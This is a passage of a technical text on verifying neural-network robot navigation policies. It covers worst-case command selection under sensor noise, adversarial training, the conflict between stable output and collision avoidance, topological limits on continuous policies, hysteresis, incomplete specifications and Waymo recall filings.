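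The last layer applies tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that many verifiers do not support. This obstacle is easier to remove because tanh always increases, so every limit on its output corresponds to a limit on its input. An engineer can therefore leave out tanh and verify the limit on its input instead. Even a successful proof would have covered only images very close to those in the dataset.

### Choosing a command for the worst case

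Instead of proving that noise cannot change the command, a robot can take the noise into account when it chooses one. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added this step to a trained network whose scores estimate the future reward of each command. Their program computes a lower bound on each score over all inputs within ε of the measured one. The robot then carries out the command with the highest lower bound. Ideally, this is

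a* = argmaxₐ min Q(x, a),

where Q(x, a) is the score of command a for input x, and the minimum covers every x in the box.

Suppose driving forward scores 0.9 for the measured input but could score as little as 0.2 for another input in the box, while turning left scores 0.7 for the measured input and at least 0.6 throughout the box. A robot with an ordinary policy drives forward, but one using the worst-case rule turns left because an obstacle might be closer than it appears.

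The calculation is fast enough to run while the robot drives. Once linear bounds replace the ReLUs, the lower bound on each score has the form

A₁x₁ + … + Aₙxₙ + c.

The minimum of the linear bound over the box is its value at the measured input minus |A₁|ε₁ + … + |Aₙ|εₙ, so no search is necessary. For a network with two layers of 64 neurons, Everett and colleagues report an average computation time of 1.85 ms with the bounds and 0.30 ms without them. They also tried tighter bounds, which take longer to compute, and the robot chose the same command as with the looser bounds more than 99% of the time when ε was below 0.1.

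They tested the method on a simulated robot that drives at 1 m/s, chooses among 11 changes of heading and has to avoid one other moving agent. Noise or a deliberate attack altered the other agent's measured position. Collisions became rarer as ε increased, but the average reward rose only up to an ε of about 0.1 and fell sharply above about 0.2. With ε = 2, the robot drove away from the other agent and never reached its target.

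Lütjens and colleagues offer two explanations for this over-caution. A large box includes situations unlike any in training, where the network's scores are unreliable. Even with perfect scores, the robot may stop or flee if every command could lead to a collision somewhere in the box.

The method recovered more of the lost reward in a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart. An attack of size 0.075 reduced the average reward from 200 to 105, and the worst-case rule with ε = 0.1 restored it to 200. The best ε was close to the size of the attack, but for random noise it was smaller than the noise level. An attacker chooses an error at the edge of the permitted range, whereas most random errors are smaller.

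The method provides a certificate that bounds how much worse the chosen command can be than the best command for the true input. Both commands are judged by the network's own scores, so the certificate is only as reliable as those scores. The rule also doesn't ensure stable output, because the lower bounds shift with each measurement and two nearby scans can still lead to different commands. Everett and colleagues propose a variant that subtracts a penalty for the gap between a command's highest and lowest possible score. If the penalty is large enough, the robot ignores performance and always selects the command with the smallest gap.

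### Training with altered inputs

Other methods change the network itself by training it on altered inputs. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes an early version that altered inputs to make the network's estimate of future reward as wrong as possible and regularly added them to the stored training examples. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), early attempts of this kind on Atari games brought only limited improvements.

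State-adversarial training makes the problem more precise by assuming an adversary that changes what the policy observes but not the actual state of the world. If a wall is 50 cm away, for example, the policy may receive any reading between 48 and 52 cm. The policy is trained to maximize its reward under the worst choice of readings.

In reinforcement learning, some policy is normally at least as good as every other from every starting state. With an adversary, such a policy may not exist, because two different states can produce the same reading, and a command that is better for one may be worse for the other.

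Output stability matters because it limits how much performance a policy can lose when its observations are altered. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) cites a proof that this loss is bounded by how consistent the policy's output is across the altered observations. The bound is relative to the policy's performance on unaltered observations, so it does not ensure good results if that performance was poor.

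Some methods train the policy and an adversary in turn. The adversary learns from runs of a fixed policy, but the policy keeps changing during training, so what the adversary has learned can quickly go out of date. Others avoid a separate adversary and add a smoothness penalty to the training objective, for example

λ · max ‖N(x′) − N(x)‖,

where x′ ranges over the inputs within ε of x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Since the exact maximum is expensive to compute, a gradient search can supply an estimate that may be too low, or a verifier's bounds can supply one that may be too high. A Lipschitz penalty limits the steepness of the network more generally.

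All of these penalties also weaken the network's response to real changes, because it cannot distinguish them from noise of the same size. In the corridor example, replacing the factor 2 with 1 halves the possible effect of noise from 0.08 to 0.04 m/s. But the robot then drives at 0.6 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s when one wall is 40 cm farther away than the other. This drawback can be even more serious when a policy must steer to one side of an obstacle.

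Claims of improved robustness also depend on the test. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on learned controllers, cites earlier studies of defences in which apparent robustness depended strongly on how researchers measured it. The gradient attack in the TurtleBot3 study missed many violations, and a policy trained against such a weak attack may have learned to withstand only that attack.

### Which disturbances do the most harm

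In *NavRL++*, Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026) measured the effect of several disturbances on the same policy, which they developed for drones and four-legged robots. The policy receives 144 distances to fixed obstacles within four metres, the position, speed and size of up to five moving obstacles, and the last two seconds of data on the moving obstacles and on the robot's own motion. It outputs a velocity.

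The disturbances included random noise in the inputs and a 30% chance of dropping a detected moving obstacle. Xu and colleagues also delayed the inputs by up to 0.1 s and the commands by up to 0.04 s, and varied the strength of the robot's response to a command by up to 40%. In simulated spaces with moving obstacles, they first tested a policy trained without these disturbances.

Missed obstacles reduced the success rate the most, by more than 5% at every level of difficulty. The other disturbances each reduced it by about 1% to 3%. Together, they reduced it by more than 10%, and by more than 15% in the most crowded spaces.

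The disturbances ranked differently in their effect on smoothness. Xu and colleagues measured control effort, the total change in commanded velocity divided by travel time. Input noise increased it the most, and all disturbances together raised it to about 2.5 times its original level. The ε–δ property with a small box therefore addresses the main cause of unsteady commands in these tests, but not the main cause of failed runs.

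Xu and colleagues then trained policies further with the disturbances switched on. They compared the policy described above with an earlier design that uses only current inputs. The figures below are averages over spaces with and without moving obstacles, with all disturbances present.

| Inputs used | Further training with disturbances | Success rate | Control effort (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | No | 92.9% | 0.093 |
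| Current only | Yes | 77.3% | 0.081 |
| Current and recent | No | 90.5% | 0.043 |
| Current and recent | Yes | 94.1% | 0.048 |

After the extra training, the success rate of the policy without a history fell from about 99% to between 66% and 71% among fixed obstacles. The policy with a history improved, especially in the most crowded spaces with moving obstacles, where its success rate rose from 76.5% to 84.0%. A likely reason is that only the policy with a history can use earlier inputs to detect an obstacle that has just vanished from the current ones.

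The history also roughly halved the control effort, while the additional training increased it slightly. The additional training therefore made the policy more reliable but not smoother. The training reward included a small penalty for changes in velocity from one step to the next, which encourages smoothness over time but does not limit how much the output changes when the input is altered.

The tests used the same kinds of disturbance as the additional training, which favours the policies that received it. In a second simulator with different physics, the final policy reached its target among moving obstacles in 81% to 94% of runs, depending on how crowded the space was. Among fixed obstacles it succeeded in at least 99% of runs, but it moved less smoothly than EGO-Planner, a conventional planning program, with an effort figure of 0.130 m/s² compared with about 0.08 m/s² for EGO-Planner.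 Xu and colleagues call smoothness the main remaining gap. In passages with less than 10 to 20 cm of room on each side, the robot can move back and forth without making progress, which they attribute to the wide spacing of the 144 distance measurements.

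## When stable output and collision avoidance conflict

Neither stable output nor collision avoidance implies the other, so an engineer has to check both. A policy that always drives forward has perfectly stable output because its command never changes. It satisfies the ε–δ property of the previous section for every ε, even with δ = 0, but it will hit any wall in its path. A policy that avoids every obstacle can still have unstable output. If it steers left around a post whenever the robot is slightly left of centre and right otherwise, moving the robot by a millimetre can reverse the command.

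A robot that never moves satisfies both. The conflict appears only when the robot also has to get past the obstacle.

### A robot driving straight at a post

The numbers in this example are invented. A robot is driving towards a post at a fixed speed and has reached the last point at which it can avoid hitting the post. To avoid it, the robot must turn left or right at 0.5 rad/s or more. Let y be the robot's offset in metres to the left of the line through the middle of the post, and let w be its turning rate, positive for left turns. The policy turns left if the robot is well to the left of the line and right if it is well to the right.

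Suppose that w depends continuously on y and changes by at most 5 rad/s per metre. Between the offsets where the robot turns right fast enough and those where it turns left fast enough, w has to rise from −0.5 to 0.5. That takes at least

2 × 0.5 / 5 = 0.2 m.

The robot turns too slowly in this band and hits the post. With a limit of 50 rad/s per metre, the band can be as narrow as 2 cm, but no finite limit removes it.

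The limit of 5 rad/s per metre is a Lipschitz bound. Requiring the ε–δ property at every offset has almost the same effect, even on a policy with small jumps. With ε = 0.02 m and δ = 0.1 rad/s, w needs at least ten steps of up to 2 cm to rise by 1 rad/s, so the band is still at least 18 cm wide. The policy can jump straight from −0.5 to 0.5 rad/s only if δ is at least 1 rad/s, which would allow a small input change to reverse the command completely.

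A robot that starts to steer earlier has a better chance of avoiding a collision, because a slight turn away from the centre line increases its offset. Suppose it drives at 1 m/s, starts out pointing straight ahead, and turns at w = 5y inside the band. It leaves the band after about 1.3 m if it starts 1 cm off centre, and after about 2.4 m if it starts 1 mm off centre. Each additional metre of travel makes the range of dangerous starting positions about nine times narrower, but a robot that starts exactly in the middle never leaves the band.

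Such narrow failures are easy to miss in testing. In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) trained policies for a simulated car that had to drive around an obstacle in the middle of its path. When evaluated from a limited number of random starts, one of the continuous policies looked as safe as a policy that could switch abruptly. The difference appeared when they started the car in the middle and 1 cm to either side, where the continuous policies blended left and right steering and drove straight on. Under a continuous policy, a physical robot moving at 0.3 m/s avoided a square obstacle when it started from the side but hit it when it started from the centre. This demonstration did not measure how often such collisions happen.

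### Switching sides under noise

A policy that jumps from w = −0.5 to w = 0.5 at y = 0 has no band if the robot measures its offset exactly. If the measurement can be wrong by up to 2 cm, a robot within 2 cm of the line may appear to be on the other side, and the policy then steers it back towards the middle.

Random measurement errors have the same average effect on steering as the band. Suppose all errors between −2 and 2 cm are equally likely and the robot is 1 cm to the left of the line. A quarter of its measurements then place it on the right, so its average turning rate is 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.25 rad/s. Within 2 cm of the line, the average rate is 0.5y/ε, where y is the robot's distance to the left of the line and ε is 2 cm. A continuous policy with a band 4 cm wide would steer the same way. Errors that always place the robot on the wrong side are worse, because they can keep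 it near the middle until it hits the post. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, calls this oscillation chattering and notes that avoiding it is one of the main reasons engineers prefer continuous control.

de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, produced such a crash with a trained policy. Their simulated vehicle moves forward at a constant speed of 1 and chooses among five sideways speeds from −1 to 1. It has to pass an obstacle and reach a target three units ahead. They trained the policy with DQN, a simpler relative of the DDQN algorithm from the TurtleBot3 study, and it learned to pass on whichever side the vehicle was already on. They then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured sideways position. The vehicle still passed the obstacle from starts 0.15 to the left and right of centre, but from the centre it crashed.

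In a second task, a policy trained with PPO had to move a point around a circle to a target and could choose any speed in either direction. With the same amount of noise, a point that started opposite the target was still near its start after four seconds. The noise kept the point from reaching the target in this task, which had no obstacles, but caused a collision in the task where the vehicle could not stop.

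Zou and colleagues address this conflict with a policy that switches between commands. Their network proposes several commands, each with a weight, and the robot carries out the one with the highest weight. They limit how steeply each proposal can change with the input, so the abrupt change comes from switching between proposals. The physical robot avoided the obstacle with this policy wherever it started. But the policy has no memory of its last choice, so noise near the switching point could make it alternate between proposals.

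### Why no continuous policy works from every start

The band in the example exists because the policy passes the post on both sides. A policy that always passes on the left never has to reverse its steering, so it can be continuous if the robot starts to turn early enough. Zou and colleagues point out that this rule can force some robots to take a much longer route. The rule also stops working if the robot may start anywhere around the obstacle.

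To see why, imagine a ring of robots around the obstacle that all run the same policy and can pass through one another. If the policy and the motion are continuous, neighbours stay close together and the ring never breaks. If every robot arrives, the ring ends up in the goal region, where it can shrink to a point. The ring would then have come off the obstacle without breaking or touching it. This is impossible on a flat floor, so at least one robot must crash or fail to arrive.

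Zou and colleagues prove this as a theorem, which says that the following six conditions cannot all hold:

1. The command depends only on the robot's current state, and it changes continuously with that state at a bounded rate.
2. The robot's motion also depends continuously, at a bounded rate, on its state and command.
3. No permitted start leads to a collision.
4. From every permitted start, the robot is in the goal region at the deadline.
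5. Every loop in the goal region can shrink to a point without touching an obstacle.
6. The permitted starts include a loop that cannot.

The problem remains when the robot makes decisions at intervals. If it holds each command for 0.2 s, nearby starting points still lead to nearby positions. Lidar can break the first condition because a reading jumps when a beam moves past a corner, so a network whose output is continuous in the readings can still produce a command that jumps as the robot moves. This helps only if the jump happens to occur where the robot must choose a side.

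An older form of the result requires the robot to settle at the goal instead of meeting a deadline. Sontag derives it from a theorem by Milnor. The set of starting positions from which a smooth law of motion brings the robot to a stable resting point can be smoothly deformed into a whole plane, so it cannot have a hole. The free space around an obstacle has a hole, so there must be some starting positions from which the robot does not settle at the goal.

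*Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary* (Koditschek and Rimon, 1990) constructs navigation functions, which guide a robot to its goal from almost every start. A navigation function works like a landscape on which the robot always moves downhill. The landscape is highest along the walls and obstacles, and its only valley is at the goal. On a flat floor with M separate obstacles, the number of valleys minus the number of saddles plus the number of peaks must equal 1 − M, so a landscape with one valley has at least M saddles. A robot that descends exactly along the ridge to a saddle stops there. The definition in *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek* therefore guarantees arrival from all starts except a set of measure zero, such as a line in a plane.

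For some vehicles, a similar obstruction exists even without obstacles. Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021), in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, consider a standard model of a wheeled robot that can drive and turn but not move sideways. They assume that the command depends continuously on the current state alone and that each starting state leads to only one trajectory. Under these assumptions, no policy can make the robot settle at an exact position and heading. Their test does not rule out settling at a position with any heading, and reaching a position is enough for mapless navigation.

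Commands that also depend on time, or on a stored choice, can avoid these obstructions. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) deliberately adds noise to the robot's motion. This noise can push the robot off a saddle point, whereas noise in the measurements can hold it at a switching point.

### Three ways to change the requirement

In the example with the post, the robot originally had to turn at 0.5 rad/s or more, in either direction, at every offset y₀, and its turn rate w could change by at most δ when the offset changed by at most ε. If δ is small, no policy that passes the post on the left for some offsets and on the right for others can meet both requirements. Each of the following changes makes it possible to meet them.

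| Change | Collision property | Stability property |
|---|---|---|
| Brake inside the band | The robot turns at 0.5 rad/s or more, or its speed is zero | As before, but for speed as well as turning rate |
| Remember the chosen side | If the stored side is left, w ≥ 0.5; if it is right, w ≤ −0.5 | Compares only inputs with the same stored side |
| Exempt the decision boundary | As before | Applies only where y₀ is more than r from the boundary |

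**Braking.** The robot has to brake early because, at 1 m/s and with the reaction time and brakes of the earlier stopping-distance example, it needs 0.7 m to stop. The property must therefore already apply at that distance from the post. The speed must also change gradually with the offset. If it may change by at most 5 m/s per metre, it takes 20 cm on each side of the 20 cm band to rise from zero to 1 m/s, so the robot slows down across a zone 60 cm wide.

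Once the robot stops, its offset no longer changes. The command in this example depends only on the offset, so the robot never moves again. This behavior satisfies the new collision property but violates the progress property.

de Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *MultiHyRL*, saw similar behaviour in simulations of a vehicle that could control its own speed. The vehicle received its distance and direction to the target and an overhead image of its immediate surroundings. An ordinary PPO policy got stuck in front of obstacles from a few starts even without noise, and from many more with noise.

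The set of starts from which the robot gets stuck can be very small. *Sensor-Based Reactive Navigation in Convex Sphere Worlds* (Arslan and Koditschek, 2016) constructs a continuous, sensor-based control law that never causes a collision and reaches the goal from almost all starts, provided the space is convex and the obstacles are separate and rounded. An engineer who wants a memoryless continuous policy to be safe from every start should therefore require it to reach the goal only from almost every start. This also changes the verifier's task, because a single start from which the robot never reaches the goal no longer disproves the property.

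Two robots at the same offset can receive opposite commands if they remember different sides, so the first condition of the theorem no longer holds. The remembered side changes only after the measured offset has moved clearly past the middle. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid switching on and off around a single temperature.

De Priester and colleagues (2022) first train an ordinary policy and find the points from which the vehicle would go either way. They divide the space there into two regions and extend each across the boundary by running the motion backwards in time. They then train a separate policy for each of the overlapping regions. The vehicle keeps its current policy until it leaves that policy's region. In the obstacle task, with the same noise as before, the vehicle reached the target from all five starting points they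 tested, including the centre.

They require the overlap to be wider than the magnitude of the noise. But if errors can be as large as ε in either direction, two measurements of the same position can differ by 2ε, so the stored side can still flip back and forth unless the overlap is wider than 2ε. The vehicle passed on its stored side from starts 0.055 to the left and right of centre, so the overlap was at least 0.11 wide. That exceeds the noise of 0.1, but an overlap wider than 0.2 is needed to rule out repeated flips under errors of ±0.1. In the circle task, the overlap was about 0.82 rad, well above the 0.2 rad needed.

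A wider overlap requires more room to manoeuvre. With errors of up to 2 cm, the two switching thresholds must be more than 4 cm apart, so each is just over 2 cm from the middle. A robot that has stored "left" may then actually be slightly more than 4 cm right of the middle and must still be able to pass on the left from there.

A verifier can treat the stored side as an extra input and check each policy separately. The steering condition and the modified stability property are both still single-decision properties. The verifier can check the switching rule by comparing the overlap with 2ε. But the command still jumps when the stored side changes, so the original stability property fails at that moment. Hysteresis ensures only that noise alone cannot make the command jump back and forth.

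The later study by de Priester and colleagues extended the method to several obstacles by also storing which obstacle the vehicle is avoiding. They tested it among eight and ten obstacles, both without noise and with position or heading errors that changed sign at every decision. The vehicle reached the target in every test, though without noise it typically took a slightly longer path than with the ordinary policy. The obstacles were far enough apart that the vehicle could see only one at a time, which makes choosing a side much simpler than in a crowded room. All of this evidence comes from simulation.

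Storing a side also requires knowing roughly where the decision boundary is. Sontag describes an alternative in which the robot keeps its chosen direction for a minimum time, so that it gets far enough from the boundary that measurement error no longer matters. The right time is hard to choose. In *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching*, de Priester and Sanfelice (2025) simulated a point that could move to any of four targets. With a fixed waiting time, the point sometimes got trapped between regions with different preferred targets. In a second version, after each switch the program predicted the point's motion and chose a new waiting time of up to half a second, and the point reached a target from every start they tested. This version needs a model of the motion, which a verifier would also have to account for.

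If the policy jumps at y = 0 but is stable on each side, the stability property holds for every y₀ more than ε from zero. An engineer can therefore exempt the boundary by choosing r = ε and prove the property everywhere else. But a policy that turns left for positive offsets and right for negative ones passes this check, and it also satisfies the collision property because it always turns at 0.5 rad/s. Noise can still make it alternate between the two turns and drive straight into the post.

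The exemption also needs a boundary defined independently of the policy's output. If the boundary is wherever the command jumps, every jump is exempt and the property rules out very little. An engineer could instead define it geometrically, for example as the positions from which the target lies almost directly behind an obstacle.

de Priester and Sanfelice offer another definition, based on estimates of future reward. Two policies must have equal estimates at the point in question, and following either one must raise its own estimate and lower the other's. The definition relies on learned estimates, so errors in them can put the exempt area in the wrong place. By their analysis, measurement errors can also pull a system back towards such an area. An engineer who exempts it from the stability property therefore still needs a closed-loop check there, with the measurement errors included.

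## Why no list of properties is complete

The rule "never touch an obstacle" covers every kind of obstacle, including those no engineer has thought of, but a verifier can check it only if someone writes a model of every obstacle and sensor. A verifier can check a narrower rule, such as "do not drive forward if the front reading is below 18.5 cm", within seconds, but that rule covers only the situation it describes.

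### Requirements on the world and requirements on readings

Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe verification as a procedure with three inputs: the system, a model of its environment, and the property that the two together must satisfy. One of their examples is an automatic emergency brake, with the property

always (vehicle moving ⇒ distance to every obstacle > Δ),

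where Δ is a minimum safe distance. This is close to passive safety. They argue that engineers can state such requirements precisely for a whole system. For a network that imitates human perception, however, they consider a formal specification "very hard, if not impossible" to write. They have derived constraints on a network's inputs from a requirement on the whole system, but these constraints only show where to search for counterexamples. They do not specify what the network should do.

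A closed-loop property still depends on a list of situations, but the list is in the model of the environment. In temporal logic, "always no collision" is a short formula, but as Manganaris and colleagues explain, it also needs a labelling function, which assigns to each state the statements that are true in it. To define "collision" for a robot, someone has to specify where the obstacles are. Sun and colleagues used a floor plan for this. If a chair is missing from the plan, driving into it does not count as a collision, and the proof still succeeds.

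If the model instead allowed obstacles anywhere, no useful policy would pass. Suppose a post 2 cm thick stands 11 cm ahead of the TurtleBot3's centre and 5 cm to the left of its path. The post lies between the front beam and the next one, so no reading changes. The robot's front edge is 6.9 cm from its centre, so the next 5 cm step hits the post. Any policy that ever drives forward can fail this way. An engineer therefore has to exclude some obstacles from the model, and the proof does not cover them.

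Safety certificates don't remove this dependence. A certificate is a function that defines a set of states the robot can stay within. When a program learns the certificate from data, engineers have to verify the certificate too. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

Some constraints on readings apply to all inputs without listing cases. One is monotonicity. In Seshia and colleagues' loan example, if two applicants differ only in income, the network should not treat the higher earner worse. For a robot, an engineer could require that shortening one reading never raises the speed. But this requirement only compares two outputs and limits neither, so a robot that always drives at full speed satisfies it. It can also be the wrong requirement. The corridor robot in the stability example speeds up when the more distant wall moves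 closer, because the robot is then nearer the middle.

### A coverage estimate for the collision queries

The estimate below of how much the three TurtleBot3 collision queries leave out is calculated from the published query intervals. Amir and colleagues did not report it.

Assume that the seven readings vary independently and uniformly between 0.135 and 1. Each reading is then at most 0.185 with probability p = 0.05/0.865 ≈ 0.058, and at least 0.2 with probability q = 0.8/0.865 ≈ 0.925. The relevant cases are those in which at least one of the three front-sector beams (the front beam and its two neighbours) reads at most 0.185. They make up

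1 − (1 − p)³ ≈ 0.164

of the total volume. Each query requires one short reading and six readings of at least 0.2, and the queries do not overlap, so together they cover

3pq⁶ ≈ 0.109.

That is about 66% of the relevant volume. The rest divides up as follows.

| Readings | Share of the relevant volume |
|---|---|
| One short front-sector reading, all others at least 0.2 (covered) | 66% |
| One short front-sector reading and at least one side reading below 0.2 | 25% |
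| Two or three short front-sector readings | 6% |
| One short front-sector reading, another between 0.185 and 0.2, sides clear | 3% |

The largest gap is cases where something is close to the robot's side, for example when it drives along a wall and meets an obstacle. The queries also cover only targets at least 0.2 away, so if the target distance varies uniformly between 0 and 1, the covered share falls to 53%.

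These shares are volumes, so they don't measure how often each case occurs in use. They assume that the readings are independent, as they might be in a room full of scattered posts, but most buildings consist of walls. When the robot faces a wall squarely, the neighbouring readings are only 15% longer than the front one. The forward query then applies only if the wall is between 17.3 and 18.5 cm away, which is 24% of the range in which the front reading is short. If the wall is at an angle of about 7° to 23° from square, none of the three queries applies at any distance, because whenever one reading is short, another is also below 0.2.

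An engineer could cover the whole relevant volume by lowering the minimum for the other readings from 0.2 to 0.135. That would bring back the counterexamples that the minimum was meant to exclude, and someone would have to separate them from the real faults. Even then, the queries would not cover the post between two beams.

### Obstacles that leave no trace in the readings

Other obstacles can go undetected even when a beam points in their direction. Clear glass lets much of a laser beam through, so the lidar may measure the distance to whatever is behind a glass door. A lidar that scans in a single horizontal plane misses a box below that plane. It also misses a tabletop above the plane, which a taller part of the robot may hit. At the top of a staircase, the beams pass over the steps, so the scan shows free space.

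In all these cases, the range readings are long. A property that applies only when some beam detects a nearby obstacle therefore doesn't constrain the policy, which can satisfy the property and still drive down the stairs.

If a glass door and an open doorway produce the same nine inputs, the policy gives the same command for both. A property that requires the robot to stop at the glass would also require it to stop at the open doorway. Adding more properties on the same inputs cannot solve this. The robot needs another sensor, such as one that points down at the floor, and that sensor's readings need their own properties.

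### Collisions with gates and chains

It can be hard to tell whether a robot missed an obstacle or responded to it wrongly. In May 2025, for example, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles because some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), mentions seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and nine more between February and December 2024. None of them injured anyone.

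Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the barriers or how it responded to detecting them. The "Description of the Cause" field in the filing contains only "NR", for "not reported", so it's unclear whether the vehicles failed to detect the barriers properly or detected them and drove on. Waymo also doesn't mention neural networks in the filing.

A property that begins "if a barrier is ahead" can expose the error when a vehicle detects a chain and keeps driving, provided that someone has written the property. If the vehicle does not detect the chain, the property never applies.

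Waymo says it had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement when NHTSA began its inquiry in May 2024. The opening summary of NHTSA's *Investigation* PE24016 covers 22 incidents, including collisions with parked vehicles and cases in which vehicles appeared to disobey traffic signals or signs. By 26 December 2024, Waymo had installed new software across the fleet, which it claims significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions.

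A map can give a vehicle more information about its surroundings, but engineers may have to correct the map too. In May 2024, a Waymo vehicle hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over at low speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* lists the map as well as the driving software among the recalled components.

### Images have no formula for "a person ahead"

Even visible obstacles are hard to define in terms of a camera's pixels. "The front reading is below 0.185" constrains one number, but no known formula over pixel values identifies images of a person ahead. The pixels change greatly if the person puts on a dark coat or steps into bright sunlight, and a life-size poster can produce pixels similar to those of a real person.

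Bukhari and colleagues report that verification is usually limited to small neighbourhoods around images in the available data, which gives no real guarantee for unseen images. They regard simple problems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, as the exception.

In their JetBot experiment, even the larger of these neighbourhoods allowed each pixel value to change by only 0.01. When the camera moves slightly, edges in the image shift by a pixel, and the brightness there can change by far more. A proof for one image might therefore not cover the next frame from the same drive.

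Seshia and colleagues propose stating properties in terms of scenes. A scene s lists meaningful quantities, such as the positions of people and the state of the road, and a rendering procedure R turns it into an image. Their version of output stability is

s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′)),

so similar scenes must lead to similar outputs, even if their images differ in many pixels. An engineer could use the same approach for collisions by requiring the robot to brake in every scene with a person less than two metres ahead.

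This gives "a person ahead" an exact meaning, but R is now a model of the camera and everything in front of it. If R cannot produce raindrops on the lens or a person in a wheelchair, the property doesn't cover those cases. Seshia and colleagues called the first work on such scene descriptions very preliminary.

### Policies with memory

Everything so far assumes that the current readings determine the command. A policy with memory also uses an internal state that it updates at every step, so two robots with identical readings can act differently because they arrived by different routes. Amir and colleagues leave such policies to future work.

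A precondition for a policy with memory has to specify which internal states it covers. If it covers all of them, the verifier may return counterexamples that rely on internal states no drive could produce. If it covers only recorded states, the check is again limited to examples, as it is with images.

The verifier can also start from the initial memory and follow every step, but each step makes the query larger. For a network the size of the TurtleBot3's, a query covering 300 decisions would have 9,600 hidden neurons. That is 25 times as many as in the full-turn queries, many of which timed out. Marabou, the verifier that Amir and colleagues used, has an extension for recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, but the extension does not determine which histories to include.

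Memory also invalidates the argument that a robot that returns to an earlier heading will turn forever. A robot with memory may leave the loop after a while, or start looping only after a long drive. The two kinds of memory discussed earlier are easier to handle. A stored side has only two values, and the policy of Xu and colleagues receives only the last two seconds of data, so a precondition can at least list those inputs.

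### Moving obstacles and rules of movement

Adding speeds to the TurtleBot3's inputs would help its policy tell an approaching person from a wall, but the property would then need an assumption about how others will move. In December 2023, a Waymo vehicle in Phoenix hit a pickup truck being towed backwards. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, Waymo describes the risk as incorrectly predicting another vehicle's motion and again reports no cause.

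The safety margin of Mitsch and colleagues does not depend on such a prediction. It covers a truck under tow but requires a lot of space. A car travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking of 5 m/s², would have to stay 34 m away from anything that might move at the same speed, so it could not drive in normal traffic.

Vehicles also have to follow rules other than avoiding collisions. Waymo recalled software in December 2025 because of how its vehicles behaved around stopped school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, this behaviour led to 12 citations and no collisions. An indoor robot can likewise avoid every obstacle and still block a wheelchair ramp or push between two people who are talking.

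Two requirements can also conflict. In May 2026, seven Waymo vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A list with one property for each hazard would also need an order of priority to settle such a case.

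### What specification languages can express

Formal languages can make such rules exact. VNN-LIB, a common format for network verifiers, expresses the precondition as linear constraints on the network's inputs and the postcondition as linear constraints on its outputs. Marzari and colleagues note that different verifiers can then check the same query. The TurtleBot3 queries fit this format well. But VNN-LIB's variables are the network's inputs and outputs, so it can express "person" only if one of those variables already represents a person.

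Temporal logics can express rules about whole trajectories, including social ones. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied. Signal temporal logic, an extension for continuous quantities, also measures how well a trajectory satisfies a rule. If a robot must stay at least 0.7 m from people and its closest approach is 0.9 m, it satisfies the rule by 0.2 m.

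Both examples assume that certain facts are already available, such as whether the conference room is occupied or how far away the nearest person is. If these facts come from a camera, the problem of describing images comes up again. Seshia and colleagues also suggest probabilistic programming languages, which can describe how likely different inputs are. An engineer could use one to state which situations a robot is expected to meet, but that description can also be wrong.

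### Hazard analysis

Engineers can search for missing properties systematically with a hazard analysis, in which they go through the parts of a system and ask how each could fail. A distance reading could be too long, too short, missing or late, and a command could come at the wrong time or not at all. They then work out what harm each failure could cause and write a requirement to prevent it.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes how one team did this for a drone that inspects underground mines. Satellite positioning does not work there, and the drone may lose its signal, so the team focused on making it fly back and land by itself. The hazards included collisions with the mine's structures and, in the worst case, a fire or explosion. A list of properties that started with collision avoidance could easily have left out the explosion.

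Another project they describe, on an underwater vehicle that follows pipes, used bowtie diagrams. These place an unwanted event in the middle, with its possible causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The diagram prompts engineers to look for several causes of each event, but the engineers still have to think of the causes themselves.

For the TurtleBot3, asking what happens if a distance reading is too long could lead an analyst to consider glass doors. The staircase is harder to find this way because every reading is correct. A hazard analysis covers the robot's parts systematically, but no comparable list exists of everything the robot might meet. A program that collects properties automatically can also miss situations that never come up while it runs.

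Requirements can also look better in simulation than they are. Farrell and colleagues describe a team that wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm for capturing space debris. Physical tests revealed hardware limitations that had not appeared in simulation. During operation, monitoring programs detected faults the team had deliberately introduced, but a monitor can only check requirements that someone has written down.

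### Restricting where the robot operates

Another response to an incomplete list is to keep the robot out of situations the list doesn't cover. In a closed-off warehouse without stairs, glass or visitors, a short list of properties can cover most of what the robot meets. ISO 3691-4 relies on this kind of control over the surroundings. The approach works only as long as someone maintains those conditions.

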